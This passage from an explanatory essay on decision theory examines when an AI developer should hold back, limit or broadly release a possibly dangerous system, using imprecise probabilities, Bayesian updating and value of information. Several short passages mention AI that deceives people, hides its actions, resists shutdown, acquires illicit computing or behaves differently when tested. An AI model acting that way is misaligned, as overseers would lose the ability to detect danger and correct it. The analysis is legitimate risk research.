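The result from Dempster's rule is odd because either expert's estimate alone would lead the developer to hold the system back. The rule multiplies the odds against a catastrophe, 85 to 15 and 80 to 20, to get about 23 to 1. That is reasonable if both experts started at even odds and each found separate evidence against a catastrophe. If they had instead both started at 1%, and separate evidence had raised one to 15% and the other to 20%, Bayes' theorem would give a combined probability of about 81%. If they had read the same articles,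 Lohn would use logarithmic pooling, the rescaled geometric average, which gives 0.174 and selects Hold. A developer therefore has to know where the experts started and whether they relied on the same evidence.

Lohn also warns that belief and plausibility aren't always lower and upper bounds on a probability, particularly when experts conflict. In this example, the two estimates are 0.15 and 0.20, and Hold is best throughout the range between them. Yager's range extends well beyond both estimates and includes values at which Broad is best. Using it as a probability set, as the illustration does, treats the experts' disagreement as evidence for those values.

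What the experts mean by the remaining 85% and 80% matters even more. If all of it is ignorance, the combined belief is 0.32 and the plausibility is 1. Asking Lohn's extra questions would at least show how much of it is ignorance. The answers would still be guesses, as Lohn concedes, and analysts have had more practice at estimating probabilities than at answering such questions.

### Dark speculation

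Experts can't estimate the probability of an event nobody has thought of. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have only imagined, and those nobody has imagined yet. They want to move events out of the last category by writing detailed scenarios and asking insurance underwriters to price them.

They take the idea from the US terrorism insurance programme, which asks insurers to estimate their losses from attacks that have never happened. In one scenario, a car bomb at a named street corner in Atlanta scatters radioactive caesium, and the wind carries it about 10 kilometres. An AI scenario could be equally specific. In one of Carpenter and colleagues' examples, a terrorist uses AI to find a nerve agent that is cheap to make, produces it in a laboratory and leaves traces in 20 New York subway cars,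 which 5,000 people ride that morning.

An agency writes the scenario and sends it to the underwriters, who estimate how likely it is over some period and how much it would cost. The underwriters also revise their estimates as real events occur. The agency then combines the estimates, publishes them with the scenario, and starts on another one. In the simplest version of the model, the total loss over a period t is

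X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t),

where N(t) is the number of catastrophes and each Z is the loss from one of them. The expected yearly loss is the average number of catastrophes a year times the average loss. For example, an attack that costs $50 billion and happens once in 200 years on average has an expected cost of $250 million a year.

Carpenter and colleagues conclude from their model that the people who write scenarios should work independently of those who price them, and that scenarios should include enough causal detail to show how someone could have prevented the harm. But each added detail makes a scenario less probable, even if it makes the scenario easier to picture, so the probability of one scenario is a poor guide to the total probability. The insurance precedent supports only half the proposal, because the terrorism programme asks insurers mainly for losses, not probabilities.

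The method is better suited to raising the bottom of a range than to lowering the top. If underwriters could show that each of ten mutually exclusive scenarios had a probability of at least 0.003, the total would be at least 0.03, and scenarios that nobody had imagined could only add to it. In the running example, minimax regret switches from Limited to Hold once the bottom of the range is above 0.025. Maximin expected value depends on the top, so raising the bottom wouldn't change its result. Carpenter and colleagues think their process can also reduce excessive pessimism, since underwriters may give little weight to a feared scenario that looks implausible once spelled out.

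### Evidence that would narrow the range

Waiting won't narrow the range quickly. Suppose one person puts the chance of extinction in the next decade at 10% and another at almost zero. Ten years without extinction would be only 1.1 times as likely under the second estimate as under the first. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* argues that a record without catastrophes can fit optimistic and pessimistic theories equally well, for instance when the pessimists expect danger only from later systems.

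Even striking events may not narrow the range, because people can draw opposite conclusions from them. In the essay's hypothetical example, an AI model finds many unknown security flaws. A pessimist might see this as proof that AI's abilities are outpacing our control over them, while an optimist might expect the warning to prompt regulation that makes everyone safer.

The essay proposes that rival camps agree in advance on an observable event that would precede a catastrophe, and on whether seeing it should raise or lower their estimates. Its example is an AI system that acquires $100 million of illicit computing resources on its own. According to Scribner, AI would have to get much better at several things before it could cause such a catastrophe, including long-term planning, hiding its actions and resisting shutdown. Researchers can test for these abilities, but the camps would still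 have to agree beforehand on what a given result means.

Smaller disasters may also provide evidence about larger ones, and Harford points out that we can observe the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives. Astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids hit Earth from the frequency of smaller impacts because they understand how the two are related. Nobody has established such a relationship for AI accidents, and a loss of control might have different causes from a costly software failure.

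Experiments can measure some frequencies that were previously unknown. Lohn cites a study in which AI models kept up a deception 85% of the time, but the study doesn't show when a model would start deceiving people outside a test or how society would respond.

To raise a sceptic's probability of catastrophe from 0.001 to the concerned group's 0.25, a developer would need evidence 333 times as likely if the system is dangerous as if it is safe. To make Broad the best policy across the whole range, it would only need to lower the top of the range from 0.25 to 0.070, which takes evidence about 4.4 times as likely if the system is safe as if it is dangerous.

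## Whether learning from a limited release changes the ranking

A limited release might provide enough evidence to make Broad the best policy throughout the range. Whether it does depends on how the developer revises its probability set and how a dangerous system would behave during the release.

### Updating one distribution at a time

The usual way to update a set of distributions is to apply Bayes' rule to each one separately. Gilboa and Marinacci compare this to a panel of experts who each learn from the evidence, while the decision-maker keeps listening to all of them, including those who predicted badly.

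Suppose the developer can run trials that do no harm whatever the result. A safe system always passes. A dangerous one passes half the time, independently in each trial, so a single failure proves that the system is dangerous. After n passes, a starting probability θ becomes

θₙ = θ × (1/2)ⁿ / [θ × (1/2)ⁿ + (1 − θ)].

If θ starts at 0.25, one pass lowers it to 0.125/(0.125 + 0.75), or 0.143.

| Passes | Range for θ | Broad's lowest expected value | Limited's lowest expected value | Maximin expected value selects | Minimax regret selects |
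|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 to 0.25 | −17.5 | −7.25 | Hold | Limited |
| 1 | 0.0005 to 0.143 | −5.71 | −1.57 | Hold | Limited |
| 2 | 0.00025 to 0.077 | 1.54 | 1.92 | Limited | Broad |
| 3 | 0.00013 to 0.04 | 5.6 | 3.88 | Broad | Broad |

Three passes are eight times as likely if the system is safe as if it is unsafe, which is more than enough to make Broad the best policy at every remaining θ.

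In the running example, a limited release is a test with these odds, because a dangerous system released that way causes a catastrophe half the time. If no catastrophe occurred, the upper probability would fall to 0.143, and withdrawing the system would still rank highest under maximin expected value. If one did occur, the developer would learn about the danger from the catastrophe itself. A limited release provides much better evidence if dangerous systems tend to cause small accidents before a catastrophe.

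Gilboa and Marinacci also describe an opposite extreme, maximum-likelihood updating, which keeps only the distributions that gave the observed result the highest probability. Before the first trial, the probability of a pass is 0.9995 under the distribution with θ = 0.001 and 0.875 under the one with θ = 0.25. After one pass, a developer using this method would discard every distribution except the one with θ = 0.001 and release broadly, even though the experts whose distributions were discarded had also expected a pass.

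### Dangerous systems that always pass

The developer may not know how often a dangerous system would fail a trial. The danger might appear only with wide use, or the system might behave differently when people test it. If the developer can't rule out that a dangerous system would pass every trial, its set of distributions includes one with θ = 0.25 under which the system is certain to pass whether or not it is dangerous. Bayes' rule then keeps θ at 0.25 under that distribution, and maximin expected value selects Hold however many trials the system passes.

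Each pass lowers the bottom of the range, so three passes widen it to between 0.00013 and 0.25. Maximum-likelihood updating doesn't help either, because it keeps exactly the distributions under which a pass was certain.

The developer can make progress if it can limit the share of dangerous systems that would always pass. Call this share s, and suppose the rest fail half the time as before. However many trials the system passes, a starting probability of 0.25 can't fall below

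0.25s / (0.25s + 0.75).

Under maximin expected value, the developer can therefore reach a limited release only if s is below about 38%, and a broad one only if s is below about 23%. A developer in this position would gain more from researching whether its tests can detect danger than from repeating them.

### Evidence that widens the range

Sometimes every possible result makes the probabilities less precise. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994) call this dilation in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* and give the example of a coin flipped twice. Each flip has a probability of exactly 1/2 of landing heads, but nobody knows how the flips are related. They might always match or always differ. Once the first flip lands, the probability of heads on the second could be anything from 0 to 1, whether the first was heads or tails.

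The same thing could happen to a developer. Suppose it knows that θ is exactly 0.05, and it has a monitoring tool that flags half of all systems. Nobody knows whether flags are more common among dangerous systems or safe ones. If the tool flags every dangerous system, a flag raises the probability of danger to 0.1 and no flag lowers it to 0. If it flags none of them, these probabilities are reversed. So whether or not the tool flags a system, the probability of danger ranges from 0 to 0.1.

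Before seeing the tool's result, the developer should choose Broad, which is worth 4.5, over Limited, which is worth 3.35. After seeing it, the developer should choose Limited under maximin expected value, whether or not the tool raises a flag, because Broad's lowest expected value is −1 and Limited's is 0.7.

This conflicts with the familiar result that, under expected value, free information is worth having before a final decision. Wasserman and Seidenfeld trace that result to Ramsey and the statistician I. J. Good. In a comment printed with their paper, Constantinos Goutis replies that dilation reveals existing uncertainty rather than creating it. The developer knew θ precisely but never knew how danger and flags were related.

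Dilation can't occur if every distribution in the set agrees on the direction of the relationship between flags and danger. A developer that could establish that flags are more common among dangerous systems would therefore avoid dilation, even without knowing how much more common. Wasserman and Seidenfeld had no measure of how often dilation affects questions people care about, but they cite two researchers who encountered it in an expert system and suggested not gathering the information that caused it.

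### Plans that the developer later rejects

The monitoring tool also makes the developer inconsistent over time. Before seeing the tool's result, the developer judges that the best plan is to release broadly whatever the result, which is worth 4.5. But once it sees the result, it prefers a limited release. A developer that foresees this change expects to get 3.35, so it should be willing to give up as much as 1.15 to keep the tool off. The harmless trials don't cause this inconsistency, because both releases do worst under the distribution that started at 0.25, however many trials the system has passed.

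*Recursive Multiple-Priors* (Epstein and Schneider, 2002) finds the same reversal in Ellsberg's urn. Suppose a person thinks the probability of black is between 1/6 and 1/2, and will learn whether the ball is yellow before learning its colour. In advance, a $100 bet on black-or-yellow is worth $66.67 and one on red-or-yellow is worth at least $50, so the person chooses black-or-yellow. If the ball turns out not to be yellow, red has a probability of at least 2/5 and black at least 1/3, so the person would now rather hold red-or-yellow. If it is yellow, both bets pay, so the person has no reason to prefer either.

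Epstein and Schneider prove that a maximin chooser avoids such reversals if and only if they update every distribution in their set by Bayes' rule and the set is rectangular. A set is rectangular if combining one member's probabilities for the next piece of news with any member's probabilities for what follows, choosing a possibly different member for each piece of news, always gives a distribution in the set. Gilboa and Marinacci describe this as a sort of independence, under which the chooser can never learn from today's news which expert to trust tomorrow.

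The drawback is a larger set. In the urn, the smallest rectangular set that contains the original one lets the probability of red range from 0.2 to about 0.56, although the person knows it is exactly 1/3. At worst, black-or-yellow is then worth only $44.44, while red-or-yellow is still worth $50, so the person becomes consistent by giving up the typical choice at the start. The rectangular set also depends on the order in which the person learns things. If the person were going to learn first whether the ball was red, the original set would already be rectangular.

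For the developer with the monitoring tool, a rectangular set must include the case where the probability of danger is 0.1 both with a flag and without one. θ then ranges from 0 to 0.1, and the developer chooses a limited release from the start, ignoring its knowledge that θ is 0.05. Epstein and Schneider accept that consistency is problematic in cases like the urn, but they think it is natural in many economic settings, where people form their beliefs one step at a time.

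Other rules face similar restrictions. *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model* (Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko, 2022) derives a condition similar to rectangularity for the smooth rule. *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes* (Marinacci, Principi and Stanca, 2023) shows that, under a standard assumption, people who value a plan by working backwards from its last stage must have constant absolute ambiguity aversion. Only about 40% of the participants in Baillon and Placido's experiment fit that description.

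### An objection to ambiguity aversion itself

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) take these difficulties as a reason to reject the whole approach. In *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, they argue that anyone who considers the typical choices in Ellsberg's urn problem rational must also accept behaviour that most economists would call absurd, such as refusing free information or letting a sunk cost affect a decision.

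Their sunk-cost example can be restated with the same urn. A person can choose to pay a fee to receive $100 if the ball is yellow. If it isn't, they then bet on red or black. By that point the fee is gone and doesn't affect what either bet pays. But someone who wants to carry out the typical choices must bet on black if they paid the fee and on red if they didn't.

Siniscalchi replies in *Two out of three ain't bad* that such behaviour reflects trade-offs that arise naturally under ambiguity. The developer with the monitoring tool must either follow its original plan, even though it would choose differently if it decided afresh, or reconsider and accept that free information may leave it worse off. Following the plan seems better here because it is worth 1.15 more under every distribution in the set. A regulator could help by requiring developers to state before a test which release will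 follow each result.

The objection is also limited, because Al-Najjar and Weinstein exclude Bewley's approach and minimax regret from their critique. Maximality, for instance, permits both releases after the monitoring tool gives its result, so the developer can carry out its plan.

### What a trial is worth

Before paying for a trial, a developer needs to know how much the result could improve its decision. Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, defines the value of information under a given rule as the increase in the best score available. For maximin expected value, this is

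max over δ of [min over p of E_p(δ)] − max over f of [min over p of E_p(f)],

where f is a single policy and δ is a plan that assigns a policy to each possible result. In the running example, the second term is 0, because the developer would otherwise hold the system back. The table gives the value of the harmless trials if a dangerous system passes half the time. Perfect information means learning for certain whether the system is dangerous.

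| Rule | One trial | Two trials | Three trials | Perfect information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin expected value | 0 | 1.56 | 4.38 | 7.5 |
| Expected value at θ = 0.0158 | 0.79 | 1.19 | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Expected value at θ = 0.1255 | 2.47 | 5.61 | 7.18 | 8.75 |

One trial is worth nothing to the maximin developer, which would hold the system back even after a pass, but three are worth a lot because they could lead to a broad release. The developer that puts θ at 0.0158 would release broadly anyway, so it benefits only if a trial exposes a dangerous system. If a dangerous system might always pass, no number of trials is worth anything under maximin expected value.

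An analyst could instead calculate the ordinary value of information at each θ and report the range. For perfect information, the range runs from 0.1 at θ = 0.001 to 8.87 at θ = 0.113. Iskandar warns against treating the maximin value as the top of this range. The maximin value is 7.5 here, which is inside the range, but in other cases it can be higher than the whole range.

Iskandar demonstrates this with two actions and two states. Each action gains 1 in a different state and loses 1 in the other, and nothing is known about the probabilities. For any single probability, perfect information is worth between 0 and 1. But a maximin chooser values each action at −1, and perfect information guarantees a gain of 1, so it is worth 2. If the chooser can toss a coin between the actions, which guarantees an expected value of 0, perfect information is worth only 1.

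Iskandar's worked example compares standard care with a treatment that reduces the side effects of chemotherapy. It combines three estimates of the treatment's effect, two of the risk of hospital admission and two of the risk of dying in hospital into 12 distributions. The probability set contains these distributions and every weighted mixture of them. The example values a year of life in full health at £20,000, and the preferred option depends on which distribution in the set is used.

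| Calculation | Value of perfect information per patient |
|---|---|
| Reference distribution | £329 |
| Lowest in the set | £84 |
| Highest in the set | £514 |
| Maximin expected value | £189 |

If research is worthwhile only when this value exceeds £250, it is worthwhile under the reference distribution but not under other distributions in the set, and the maximin value doesn't exceed £250 either. At a threshold of £50, research is worthwhile under every distribution. The highest value comes from a mixture under which the two treatments tie, so checking only the 12 original distributions would have put the top of the range too low, at £349.

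Iskandar also proves that information never has negative value under maximin expected value if the chooser can adopt a plan that ignores it. He thinks research normally meets this condition, since nobody has to act on inconclusive results. The developer with the monitoring tool is also free to ignore the result, but maximin requires it to act on the result once it is in, so the developer needs a way to commit in advance to ignoring it. Iskandar relates his theorem to earlier work by the philosophers Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele, who showed that a maximin chooser making decisions in sequence may have to pay to avoid free evidence.

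### Gradual adoption with a single prior

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models how quickly an economy should adopt a technology such as generative AI. The new technology makes output grow faster than the old one does, but it may turn out to have disastrous uses. If a disaster strikes, some sectors that have adopted the new technology can't switch back to the old one, and the damage is proportional to the new technology's capability.

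Their planner starts with a single probability of disaster, μ, of 20%. They take about 10% from a survey on existential risk and double it to cover lesser harms. If there is going to be a disaster, it arrives at a rate λ of 5% a year. As long as none arrives, Bayes' rule lowers μ at the rate

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ).

The planner should adopt the technology first in the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage, then extend it slowly, and speed up once a disaster has become unlikely. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%. Adoption should be slower when growth is faster because faster growth raises the damage from a disaster, and the benefits lost to a short delay are small compared with those still to come.

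Acemoglu and Lensman's formula gives very different dates for full adoption depending on which end of the running example's range is the single prior.

| Starting probability of disaster | 2.6% growth | 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 20% | 43 years | 59 years |
| 25% | 47 years | 64 years |

Adoption is gradual at all three starting probabilities, and faster growth slows it at all three, so neither result depends on the prior, although at 0.1% adoption is over almost at once. A planner that applied maximin expected value to the whole range would follow the 25% timetable, because a higher probability of disaster makes every sensible plan worse. Under E-admissibility, both the 1.3-year and 47-year timetables would be permissible.

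Acemoglu and Lensman also show that a "regulatory sandbox" can improve on an unregulated market when firms bear only part of the damage they cause. In the sandbox, sectors with low potential damage may use the technology freely, and the rest must wait until a set date. The best date depends on the 20% figure, but the case for having some sandbox doesn't.

In their model, gradual adoption helps because fewer sectors are exposed while society learns. They assume that society learns at the same speed however many sectors adopt the technology, so a planner who held it back entirely would learn just as much. The model therefore gives less support to learning through a limited release than it may seem to. They leave deliberate experimentation, in which early use produces the evidence, to future work.

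The model also treats λ as known, and uncertainty about it could make plans inconsistent again. Suppose μ starts at 20% and no disaster has happened. In year 10, the chance of a disaster within a year is about 0.66% if λ is 5% and 0.41% if λ is 2.5%. By year 40 the order has reversed, with about 0.16% for the higher λ and 0.21% for the lower, because a quiet period is less reassuring when disasters take longer to arrive. A maximin planner that knew only a range for λ would treat different values as the worst case at different times, and could end up rejecting the timetable it had set.
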